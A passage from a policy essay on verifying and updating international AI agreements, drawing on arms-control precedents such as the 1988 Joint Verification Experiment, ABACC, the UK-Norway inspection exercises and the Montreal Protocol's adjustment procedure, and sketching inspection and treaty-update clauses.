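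*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* is more sceptical about readiness. Its author knows of no prototype accurate enough to give confidence that checks on inference would substantially slow training, and considers the question open because nobody has yet demonstrated a sufficiently complete system.

A joint test between rivals would be more persuasive than one run by a single country. Amodo cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists each measured an underground nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The two governments used it to compare methods before settling the verification rules for a treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests. The United States and China could similarly install taps on a small cluster that runs only a public model. Neither country would expose a secret, and both would learn how often the equipment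 raises a false alarm. They could also let each other's experts plant false segments to check whether the sampling catches as many as the formula predicts.

### Hidden sites, small clusters and better algorithms

Undeclared sites are the greatest obstacle to checking any claim about a whole country. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of looking for secret data centres, because few factories make the chips and monitoring can start there. Chips that have already left are harder to trace. Even for smuggled chips alone, the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate is hundreds of times the size of a cluster of a few thousand chips. The two countries would need a much better inventory of chips before either could credibly claim to have declared everything.

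Small and dispersed clusters are a problem even if every chip is on a list. Baker and colleagues limit their methods mainly to thousands of chips working for months, partly to avoid intruding on ordinary computer users. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, so verification would have to include small data centres, with more inspections, more equipment and more companies with secrets to protect. *Beyond Training* identifies inference spread over several places as one of the hardest problems for any single jurisdiction, which gives even distrustful states a reason to work together on it. Small-scale use may also be dangerous in itself, and several available methods cannot detect it reliably.

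Better algorithms gradually make any fixed limit on training compute less useful. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, training that once took 8,000 chips would take 1,000 after three years. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to monitor more and more ordinary computing. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can keep a particular capability out of reach indefinitely. They think its role is to oversee the newest and most capable systems long enough for governments to understand what these systems can do and prepare defences before the same capabilities spread.

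## Deciding who inspects and what stays secret

An inspector who enters a data centre to check one claim can learn other things, such as how many chips the building holds and how the operator connects them. A government may therefore refuse an inspection even when it has kept its promise. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this risk of exposure is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons.

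### Too little access and too much

Coe and Vaynman model a bargain between a state that could arm in secret and a state that monitors it. Monitoring has to make detection likely enough to deter cheating, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it learns, for instance by attacking, than by keeping the agreement. If detecting cheating requires more access than the monitored state can safely allow, no level of access will satisfy both states. The model implies that if inspections could reveal only whether the monitored state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

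The minimum inspection needed to detect cheating rises when a state could cheat quickly, gain a lot by it or hide the forbidden work among civilian activities. The maximum a state can safely accept falls when it keeps other secrets in the same place. Iraq in the 1990s had both problems. The office that concealed its weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors could not investigate it without learning how to reach him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the inspections that could have confirmed this, and the United States invaded in 2003.

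A better inspection method can sometimes make an agreement possible. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and any place, then realised that it could not accept such inspections of its own factories. American officials later devised a sensor for the exit of a single missile factory. It could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two governments signed the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles knowing that these checks could miss some violations.

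Unequal power can raise the minimum detection rate that one state needs from inspections and lower the maximum that the other will accept. Suppose a strong state wants an 80% chance of detecting a violation, and its satellites and informants would find 60% of violations. It needs inspections that independently catch half of the rest, since 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A weak state that wants the same 80% chance, but whose own intelligence would find only 10% of violations, needs inspections that catch about 78% of the rest. If the host will accept no inspection with a detection rate above 60%, only the strong state can reach an agreement.

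A weaker state can safely allow less inspection because a powerful inspector can act on what it learns, as Iraq feared. A leading AI power may also have to limit inspection by a small state. The small state may be unable to use a stolen training method, but its officials could sell the method to the leader's main rival, or the rival could take it from their computers.

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe study how the mix of civilian and military uses affects cooperation. Their chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues places AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. They argue that inspecting a nuclear power plant reveals little about a country's conventional forces, but inspecting a general-purpose AI model would probably expose its algorithms, its training data and how the state uses it. They therefore reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

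Inspection conflicts sharply with secrecy under a rule on how armies use AI, because an inspector would have to look inside weapons. The conflict is smaller for a narrow claim, such as that certain servers run only a tested model, because comparing hashes can confirm which model is running without revealing it. Negotiators can narrow what they ask to verify until inspectors need no more access than the host will allow, but they will then know less about everything else the host does.

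### Four kinds of inspector

States can inspect each other, or leave the work to an international inspectorate, a regional body or third states that both sides trust.

| Arrangement | Independence | Expertise | Cost | Exposure of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals inspect each other | High, since each team reports to its own government | High if both build frontier AI | Each side pays for a full team, which few weak states can afford | Highest, since a rival can use what it sees |
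| International inspectorate | Depends on who funds and staffs it | Potentially high, after years of recruitment | Large but shared | Any member may plant a spy |
| Regional body | Good against outside pressure, weaker if members collude | Limited to what the region has | Moderate, shared by a few states | Limited to a few nationalities |
| Trusted third states | Depends on their alliances and trade | Usually needs special training | Low for the parties if the third states pay | Low if they cannot use the secrets and can protect them |

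The United States and the Soviet Union tried mutual inspection in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had not ratified it, and the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) traces the accusations to a measurement error. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from their seismic waves, using a formula based largely on tests in Nevada, where hot rock weakens the waves. The same formula had once put an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska at 300 kilotons. The analysts corrected for the difference in rock, but by only about half as much as their data suggested.

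The two governments agreed to one explosion in Nevada in August and one at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September. Both teams brought monitoring equipment to both sites, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*. They compared seismic measurement with CORRTEX, an American method that uses a cable buried about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it shortens indicates the size of the explosion. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that each side would test both methods and share the data.

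In Nevada, CORRTEX measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS said Soviet seismic instruments had measured 140 kilotons, as planned. Nobody accused the United States of cheating, and the Senate approved the treaty in 1990. The episode is a good argument for allowing a margin of error, as the treaty already did by excusing one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

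Participants also valued the personal contact. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, called it the main result, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. But relations had thawed under Gorbachev before the experiment, so it is weak evidence that joint tests create trust between governments that are not already seeking it.

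Technical obstacles may not explain every failed agreement. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations exaggerated the uncertainty of seismic methods because they did not want a complete ban on nuclear tests. CORRTEX suited this purpose because it needs a hole prepared beside a known test and cannot detect secret tests. Paine worked for a group that favoured a ban, but a former Pentagon official made the same accusation in 1988. When a government says that an inspection would expose its secrets, negotiators should ask which secrets and offer a version that hides them. If the government rejects every version, it probably objects to the limit itself.

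An international inspectorate lets weaker states take part in inspections. Carlson (2019) explains that states without nuclear weapons want to help check disarmament so that the process is transparent and credible. The main objection is that inspectors could spread knowledge of how to build the weapons, but Carlson points out that much of the work involves no sensitive information. An AI inspectorate could similarly let staff from many countries count server racks and check seals without letting foreign staff handle model weights.

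Argentina and Brazil, whose military governments had pursued nuclear technology as rivals, have the best-known regional arrangement. A cooperation agreement in 1980 led to informal meetings of experts, and in 1985 the countries' civilian presidents declared that both programmes would be peaceful, according to Physics Today's *ABACC to the future*. In July 1991 the two countries created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro. ABACC runs a common accounting system for nuclear material and sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. Under a further agreement that December, the IAEA also applies its own safeguards. ABACC had carried out 1,200 inspections by September 2010 (Valente, 2010, *Nuclear Safeguards System an Example for the World*), or roughly 65 a year.

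The IAEA's role guards against collusion, because two neighbours could agree to overlook each other's violations. A regional agency can also accept some secrecy. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its enrichment plant in Resende. After months of dispute, the IAEA accepted a compromise that let inspectors check the pipes and valves around the centrifuges while screens hid the centrifuges' design.

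Bandarra (2025), in *A verification cotton” between crystals*, credits ABACC, the joint nuclear inspectorate of Argentina and Brazil, with helping both states to join the global non-proliferation system as credible partners. But ABACC came after a decade of improving relations, so it is better evidence that a joint inspectorate can sustain trust than that an inspectorate can create it. The two countries also had comparable nuclear programmes and could inspect each other on similar terms, while most regions have no frontier AI developers to inspect. A regional AI body in Africa or Southeast Asia would therefore mainly represent its members when dealing with data centres elsewhere.

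Inspectors from a third state avoid some of the problems of rival inspectors, but Coe and Vaynman warn that the third state may be biased and keep quiet about a violation, or that one party's spies may infiltrate its team. China might suspect British inspectors of sharing what they saw with the United States, Britain's close intelligence partner. Singapore has led joint AI tests and might be easier for both China and the United States to accept, though it depends on trade with each.

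### What Britain and Norway practised

Since 2007 Britain and Norway have studied how a state without nuclear weapons, such as Norway, could help check that another country had dismantled a bomb. The non-proliferation treaty forbids Britain, which has nuclear weapons, to help Norway learn how to make a bomb, so the two practised managed access, meaning inspection rules that let an inspector confirm an agreed fact without seeing other secrets.

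*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes an exercise held in Norway in June 2009 in which the two countries swapped roles. Norwegians played the nuclear-armed hosts and Britons played the inspectors, with radioactive cobalt standing in for plutonium. The hosts took the inspectors' phones and watches, covered sensitive objects, escorted the inspectors and released their notes only after reading them. The hosts also supplied all the equipment for the secure area. The inspectors marked the seals with glitter in glue, which set in a random pattern that the hosts could not easily copy. They later compared photographs to see whether anyone had replaced a seal.

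They checked the object itself with an information barrier, a device that makes a secret measurement and releases only an agreed answer. A detector recorded the radiation from a sealed container, and software compared the reading with the declared material. A green light meant the material was there, and a red light meant it was absent or there was too little of it. The device then deleted the measurements. Because a single light is easy to fake, the two countries designed the device together and made it from parts that inspectors could take away and examine. It measured real plutonium in later tests.

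The inspectors were highly confident that they had followed the same object throughout, but they could not tell whether it had been the declared type of bomb in the first place. The researchers call this the "initialization problem". Secrecy was also imperfect, because the inspectors at times outnumbered the host's staff and some had the chance to take measurements unsupervised.

In December 2010 Norwegians inspected a mock facility at a British nuclear weapons site. *The United Kingdom - Norway Initiative* (2012) explains that the planners told the British hosts to put security first and not to volunteer help. The hosts refused to provide floor plans and allowed only four inspectors in at a time, for at most 75 minutes. The inspectors thought "facility" meant the room with the container, while the hosts meant the whole building, so the inspectors spent much of their time changing into protective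 clothing. They completed their tasks but had little confidence in the results.

The researchers conclude that a cooperative host can raise confidence. However, the site, the inspectors and the task also changed between the exercises, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of cooperation. Britain and Norway are also allies, and a rival host might obstruct inspectors far more. The initiative's later review, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), distinguishes trust in another state from confidence in one's own ability to detect its misconduct. It argues that a good inspection system should produce high confidence even where there is little trust. Unequal states therefore need to agree on procedures in advance, so that the weaker state's inspectors do not depend on the host's goodwill during the inspection.

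### Inspecting a data centre for a weaker state

Suppose Kenyan hospitals use an American company's medical model that runs in a data centre in Virginia. The company claims that the servers answering the hospitals' questions run only the version that passed an agreed safety test. Kenya wants to check that the company has not substituted a cheaper model or altered the tested one.

The company should put those servers in a separate room, so that inspectors do not have to walk past equipment that serves other customers or trains new models. Four inspectors could enter: one Kenyan, two from an inspectorate that Kenya shares with other states, and a leader from a third country that both governments have accepted. The United States could object to individual inspectors when the yearly list is drawn up, but not on the day of a visit. A written agreement should define the room, the servers and the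 "Kenyan traffic", and preparatory visits should let both sides find misunderstandings.

Both sides could approve a public design for the network taps. The company would buy 20 taps. Inspectors would choose ten at random to take apart in a laboratory and five of the rest to install. If the company had tampered with four of the 20, there would be a 96% chance that the laboratory received at least one of them. If it had tampered with only one, there would be a 50% chance that the laboratory received it and a 25% chance that inspectors installed it. Inspectors should add their own random marks to the seals and keep the chosen taps in sight until they install them. In the 2010 exercise, both sides lost sight of the seals between selection and use.

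Kenya can also do part of the checking from home, without access to the data centre. Hospital staff could send test questions through ordinary accounts and save the answers. The secure checking facility could later run the declared model on the same questions and compare the results. This method fails if the company can recognise the test questions and send only those to the approved model.

The inspectors would release a verdict of "consistent", "unresolved" or "contradicted", along with the number of samples they had compared and the expected rate of honest errors. They would not release patients' questions, model weights or the number of chips. Figures that are harmless alone can reveal a secret when combined, as the British and Norwegian researchers warn. Daily sample counts, for instance, might show how fast the company's business was growing, so quarterly totals would be safer. Because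 the stronger government could otherwise suppress an embarrassing result, both governments should receive the verdict at the same time, and Kenya should be free to publish it.

An appeal needs evidence, but the British-Norwegian device destroyed its evidence as soon as its light came on. The data centre should instead keep sealed records for 90 days, encrypted so that neither side could open them alone. Either government or the company could appeal within 14 days. Different inspectors would check a new sample, and a panel of three would decide by majority. Each government would name one member, and they would draw the third by lot from a list agreed beforehand, so that neither could block an appeal by refusing to appoint anyone. Urgent incident notices would go out without waiting for the panel.

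### Whether small states should pool inspectors

Even with these rules, Kenya would depend on others for inspectors, chips and intelligence, and on the very service it was checking. In the 2009 exercise, the host felt its negotiating position was slightly weaker because it had invited the inspectors and had no right to inspect them in return. A real company could reverse the inspectors' advantage by threatening to withdraw its model from Kenyan hospitals.

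Pooling helps most with inspectors. Suppose a competent team needs six specialists who each cost $200,000 a year. A country that hired its own team would pay $1.2 million a year. Ten countries that shared 18 specialists would pay $360,000 each and could send out three teams at once. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity for verification. States without an institute would need the right to join and to have their own staff trained, or they would again rely on others' results.

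Chips are harder to pool. At the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues assumed, 64 advanced chips would cost a shared laboratory about $1.9 million, plus servers and power. Owning them would secure the laboratory's computing time, but it would still need foreign suppliers for replacements and repairs, and would have to trust that the chips worked as claimed. Buying both American and Chinese chips would reduce its dependence on either country.

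A pooled inspectorate could buy commercial satellite images and take confidential reports from company employees, but it could not replace a great power's spies. If a strong state offered a tip, the inspectorate could use it to decide where to look, then base its verdict only on what its own staff found. It should not pass information back to that state. After American intelligence used inspection teams in Iraq for its own purposes, Iraq could plausibly treat the inspectors as part of the campaign against its government.

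A pool also gives outsiders a single target. One spy on the shared staff could learn about inspections for ten countries, and a strong state could offer one member cheap chips in return for blocking an inspection. Members should therefore rotate inspectors between cases, give each inspector only the files for the current case, and let any member request an inspection without the others' consent.

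## Keeping the rules current as AI changes

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells want regulation to keep up with AI without exceptional measures. This is harder between states than within one, because an international rule can take years to negotiate and may be out of date when it takes effect. Technology changes faster than the law that governs it, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. In their July letter, AI employees used "pacing" differently, to mean slowing AI development itself. The usual remedy for the pacing problem is adaptive regulation, meaning rules that include a lawful procedure for changing them.

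The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it would rise sixteenfold during a three-year negotiation. The record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months, which would make it about 35 times as large after three years. Neither trend is certain to continue, and growth in chip sales has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year.

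Test scores have risen even more abruptly. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was about 5% in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that later models raised it to 13%, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a further rise to 38%. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the tier as saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

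These figures show how quickly the effect of a fixed number in a law can change, though they do not measure danger. A sixteenfold rise in chip sales does not make models 16 times as dangerous, and a model that solves every FrontierMath problem may or may not be good at attacking networks. Suppose negotiators set a compute threshold just below the largest training run in the world, and the largest run then grows in step with chip sales. Three years later, a run one-sixteenth the size of the largest would cross the threshold, so the rule would cover many more developers. If better algorithms also halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model as capable as the one that first worried negotiators would need only an eighth of the compute and would fall below the threshold.

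The parties would have to raise the threshold sixteenfold to keep covering only the largest runs, but cut it to an eighth to keep covering the original ability. These two thresholds differ by a factor of 128, so a treaty has to state the purpose of its threshold before anyone can update it sensibly.

Thresholds based on tests become outdated in another way. Once all new models score near the top of a test, it is useless for ranking them, but a high score can still trigger a safeguard. If every new model can disable a simulated power grid, governments know enough to require protection against that skill, but they need a harder test to find out what else the models can do.

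### Procedures for lawful change

Many treaties put their purposes, main duties and voting rules in a stable main text and their technical details in annexes. When states ratify the main text, often with their legislatures' approval, they also accept a simpler procedure for changing the annexes. Because legislators consent to this procedure once instead of to every change, states can update the annexes quickly without emergency powers.

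The table compares six ways of changing a rule. In the first, used at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, a state's silence counts as acceptance.

| Procedure | Trigger | Proposer | Vote | Time to effect | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit acceptance for IMO rules on pollution from ships | None required | Any party | Two-thirds of parties voting | At least 16 months after adoption | Yes, by objecting; the change fails if a third of parties object, or parties with half the world's shipping tonnage |
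| Adjustment under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Expert assessment | Any party | Consensus, or two-thirds with separate majorities of developing and other countries | Six months after official notice | None, short of leaving |
| Change to the chemical lists of the Chemical Weapons Convention | None required | Any party | None if the Executive Council recommends the change and no party objects within 90 days; otherwise all parties decide, by two-thirds if consensus fails | 180 days after notice of approval | None, short of leaving |
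| EU delegated act on the AI Act's compute threshold | Technical change that makes the threshold outdated | European Commission | None, but the European Parliament or the Council can block it | After three months for objections, or six if either asks for longer | None for member states |
| Sunset clause | A date fixed in advance | Whoever wants to keep the rule | Whatever the treaty requires for renewal | On the expiry date | Any group that can block renewal can end the rule |
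| If-then commitment | A test result or event named in advance | Nobody at the time | None at the time | Immediately or by a preset deadline | None, though a state can dispute the result |

The IMO adopted tacit acceptance after an older method failed. Under its 1960 convention on safety at sea, two-thirds of the parties had to accept each amendment expressly, and none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 took effect. Under the 1974 convention, silence counted as acceptance, so governments that did nothing no longer held up a change.

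Tacit acceptance, however, only helps after the parties have adopted a change. IMO members approved a carbon-pricing system for ships in 2025, but a group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked its formal adoption later that year. Most members, including the EU, China, Brazil and small island states, still supported it, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). Another attempt ended on 4 December 2026 with a three-page outline and no legal text. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that an American official threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that supported the plan. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that several delegations also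 thought compulsory payments fell outside the annex's scope. An AI treaty should therefore list the kinds of rules that its annexes may contain.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists certain chemicals in schedules and requires states to declare them and allow inspections. In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding agents from this family to the strictest schedule, and Russia made its own proposal. The parties adopted additions by consensus in November 2019, and these took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. The procedure worked despite a bitter dispute between the parties, but chip sales would grow eightfold in that time at today's rate.

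A sunset clause keeps an outdated rule from staying in force just because nobody revisits it, but it also lets a party that wants the rule gone get its way by blocking renewal. New START, for example, expired without a replacement. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty initially ran for 25 years, and its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. Sunset clauses are safer for a temporary reporting duty than for the main limit on a dangerous capability.

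If-then commitments are the fastest because the parties negotiate the response before they need it. IFP recommends that CAISI draft guidelines for AI systems that automate AI research, including risk thresholds and if-then commitments. It wants CAISI to consult foreign AI companies and independent evaluators as well as American developers. If a model crossed a threshold, governments and companies would consider moving staff and computing power from the risky research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. IFP does not ask anyone to commit to these guidelines yet, and thinks their main value is in making government and industry plan ahead. Between rivals, a plan that neither side had committed to would be much weaker, since each could abandon it once a threshold was crossed.

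The first list of thresholds can be incomplete. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that the two countries begin with a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" and expand it over time. Starting narrow makes an initial agreement easier, but every expansion could require a new negotiation unless the agreement also includes a procedure for adopting changes.

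### How the Montreal Protocol adjusts its limits

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits the production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already listed by making an adjustment, which binds all of them. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties made adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. The original treaty required developed countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons by 1998. An adjustment in 1990 replaced that target with a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 moved the deadline up to 1996.

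The parties assess the controls at least every four years, using expert panels' reports on the science, technology and economics, and may then adjust them. The secretariat must send out any proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. *Article 2*, published by the UN Environment Programme, requires the parties to try to reach consensus and allows a vote only as a last resort. The decision takes effect for all parties, including those that voted against it, six months after official notice unless the parties choose another date.

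In practice this takes somewhat longer. The parties adopted a set of adjustments on 7 December 1995, and these took effect on 5 August 1996 (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 1996). Those eight months, plus six months' advance notice, make 14 months from proposal to effect. AI chip sales would roughly triple in that time and grow about fortyfold in the four years that can pass between assessments. An AI treaty could follow the same steps in the same order but would need much shorter intervals.

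The voting rule is more useful as a model. A decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast, including majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting. Neither group can therefore impose a rule on the other, and no single country has a veto. Suppose 110 developing and 40 other countries vote, so a proposal needs at least 100 votes. If all the developing countries vote yes and all the others vote no, it gets 110 votes but fails because it lacks a majority of the other countries. If 70 developing and 30 other countries vote yes, it passes.

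The treaty's original 1987 rule favoured the largest users by requiring supporters of an adjustment to represent at least half of total consumption of the controlled chemicals. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) records the change to separate majorities. An AI treaty that weighted votes by compute would repeat the original problem, because the United States, with about 72% of the compute added since 2022, could block any change alone.

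How states are grouped matters as much as the majorities required. If the United States and China formed a group of two, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. Under the Montreal Protocol, a developing country qualified for special treatment if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the original controlled chemicals per person each year. An AI treaty could also group states by a measurable criterion, such as the share of the world's AI compute on their territory, although the uncertainty about China's total shows that states could dispute even this number.

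Developing countries could also delay the main controls, initially by ten years. During the delay they had to keep their consumption below a ceiling, so it could not grow without limit while other countries cut back. A developing country that cannot comply because it has not received the promised money or technology can notify the secretariat. The other parties may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have considered its case at their next meeting.

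### The EU's compute threshold and postponed duties

Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission and take on additional duties, such as evaluating the model and reducing its risks, but can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if other evidence, such as its abilities or number of users, justifies it.

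Using 10²⁵ operations is no longer exceptional. By Epoch AI's count, the largest data centre in June 2025 had the computing power of 300,000 H100 chips. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, the centre could complete 10²⁵ operations in about 23 hours.

The Act requires the Commission to change the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Better algorithms may justify a lower threshold, while cheaper hardware may tempt the Commission to raise it so that fewer companies fall under the rule. If the threshold rose to 10²⁶, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would no longer be presumed risky, although its abilities had not changed.

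The EU used ordinary legislation to postpone other parts of the Act. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the change as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

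The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready. A duty that nobody knows how to meet may cost companies money without protecting anyone, so postponing it can be sensible. But the delay has lasting effects, because a company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling the same type and model under the old rules as long as the design does not change significantly. The postponement therefore lets more systems enter the market before the duties apply. It also rewards companies that waited over those that prepared on time, which conflicts with IFP's advice that AI policies should not systematically disadvantage the more cautious.

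The same law made other rules stricter. It prohibits AI systems designed to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also prohibits systems that lack adequate safeguards and foreseeably produce such material. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) notes that the law did not defer the duties for general-purpose models. The episode shows that a legislature can adapt AI rules in about eight months through normal procedure, and that a fast change can tighten rules as well as loosen them.

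### An update clause for an AI threshold

The following clause combines an if-then commitment with a faster version of the Montreal procedure. Annex A would contain tests of dangerous skills, and Annex B would contain the safeguards each test result requires. The numbers are illustrative.

1. When a model succeeds in at least 20% of attempts at a test in Annex A, its developer shall apply the matching safeguards in Annex B within 72 hours.
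2. A panel of 15 experts, with no more than two from any state, shall review the annexes every six months, and within 14 days if three parties request it.
3. Any party or the panel may propose a change. If the parties do not reach consensus within 30 days, they shall vote.
4. A change requires two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of the voting parties with at least 1% of the world's AI compute on their territory and a majority of the other parties voting.
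5. A stricter rule takes effect after 60 days. A looser rule takes effect after 180 days, and the panel must first publish an assessment of the added risk.
6. By ten votes, the panel may require developers to test for and report a danger that Annex A omits. This duty begins after 14 days and ends 180 days later unless the parties add it to the annexes.
7. A party may reject a stricter rule for up to 12 months if it publishes its reasons. The previous rule continues to bind it.
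8. A party with less than 0.1% of the world's AI compute has two extra years to carry out a change. During that time, it may not host a model that would require safeguards under the new rule but has none.

Suppose a new model disables a simulated power grid in 60% of attempts, compared with 5% for the best earlier model. The clause works well here because the developer must apply the agreed safeguards within three days, without waiting for a meeting. But it works only if the developer tests the model before release, since the safeguards may be useless once anyone can download the weights.

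A jump in a skill that nobody tests is harder to handle. The panel could meet within 14 days and start a testing and reporting duty 14 days later. A full rule would take about 104 days: 14 for the review, 30 for the proposal and 60 before it took effect. Chip sales would grow by about 30% in that time, whereas they would triple during a Montreal-style adjustment. Even this would be too slow in IFP's most worrying scenario, in which automated research produces a large jump in capabilities every week or even every day. The parties would then have to rely on general if-then rules, such as a duty to pause when a model improves faster than its developer can test it.

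A leading state cannot block a change alone under this clause, but it may need only a few allies to do so. Suppose nine parties each have at least 1% of the world's AI compute and 61 have less. If the leader and three others in the first group oppose a change, it can still pass with the support of the other five and 42 of the 61. If the leader persuades one more of the nine, the change fails even if all 61 support it. The threats reported in the shipping talks show how a powerful state might get that fifth vote. A secret ballot would make such threats less effective, but citizens would not know how their governments had voted.

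The old safeguards would stay in force during a deadlock because they have no expiry date. The panel could still require testing and reporting against the leading state's wishes, though that state and its allies could wait for the requirement to lapse. A fair vote gives weaker states a real say in the standards, but it cannot make the leading state comply. That state might reject the new rule for a year or leave the treaty if it lost a vote. If it were the United States, the rule would then not cover most of the best models.

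A small state with three AI officials might need the full two years to adopt a new test. In the meantime, it could use another party's results if the parties recognise each other's tests. The ban on hosting unprotected models, the equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's consumption ceiling, prevents a developer from moving to that state to avoid the new rule. The clause should also copy the protocol's protection for states that are late because promised help has not arrived.

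Frequent updates are also a problem for such a state, because with a review every six months, the annexes could change four times before its first deadline. Its officials might spend two years introducing a test that everyone else had abandoned. Each update should therefore contain the complete current text, and a state that is behind should be free to skip the versions in between. If the changes still came too fast, the smaller parties could use their separate majority to vote down the next update.

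## Giving weaker states a reason to join and stronger states a reason to stay

A vote on the rules gives smaller states little protection if the leading state can leave whenever it loses a vote, and a small state has little reason to join if membership brings it only paperwork. Each state will compare membership with what it could have outside. Suppose a small state values the models and technical help it would receive at 10 and puts the burden of its obligations at 3. Membership is worth 7, so the state joins if staying out would be worth only 5, for instance because it could download free models without accepting any duties. If the leader later delivers half of what it promised, membership is worth 2 and the small state is better off leaving.

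Some benefits of an agreement also reach states that haven't joined. If the United States and China made their models safer, Kenya would be safer whether or not it had signed. Economists use the term "free riding" for taking such benefits without contributing. To discourage it, an agreement needs benefits that only members receive.

### Matching offers to obligations

| Offer | Who values it most | Obligation it could buy | How the offer can fail |
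|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models and compute | States that train no frontier models | Guarding chips and weights, reporting how they are used | The provider suspends access |
| Help with evaluation | States with few AI specialists | Testing models before hospitals or ministries use them, sharing the results | The skills leave with the visiting experts |
| A vote | Weaker states and middle powers | Applying rules that passed over their objection | The strongest members settle the text beforehand |
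| Protection from harm | Any state whose networks foreign AI agents can reach | Keeping a contact point, reporting incidents at home | Notices arrive late or not at all |
| Assurance about rivals | The United States and China | Accepting tests, declarations and inspections | The evidence is too weak to reassure anyone |
| Market access | Developers and their home governments | Meeting the members' common standards | The market is too small to matter |

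Developers would probably agree to testing in exchange for market access, but not to holding back their models. A developer that earns $1 billion a year in member countries would spend $200 million on tests to keep selling there, but it would not hold back a model that it expected to earn $3 billion elsewhere. States are most likely to accept a limit on frontier development in return for assurance that their rivals are limiting themselves too, and each of the two leading states depends on the other for that assurance.

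The value of a vote depends on the rules and powers of the body in which it is cast. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* cites the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, who ask whether votes are equal or weighted, how large a majority a decision needs, whether groups of similar states must approve it separately, and whether the result is binding. An equal vote in a council that can only make recommendations is worth little, so a state should not accept inspections in return for it.

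Delivery in instalments protects both sides. A weaker state could open a tenth of its data-centre records to inspectors each year and receive a tenth of the chips the stronger state had promised. If either state stopped, the other would have lost at most one year's instalment.

### Three older bargains

| | Nuclear non-proliferation treaty | Montreal Protocol | Financial Action Task Force |
|---|---|---|---|
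| Membership | 191 states have joined; India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 | 198 parties, including every UN member | 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards |
| What weaker states give | No nuclear weapons, and inspections | An end to listed chemicals | Laws and supervision against money laundering |
| What they get | Civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament | Extra time and payment of their extra costs | Normal access to international banking |
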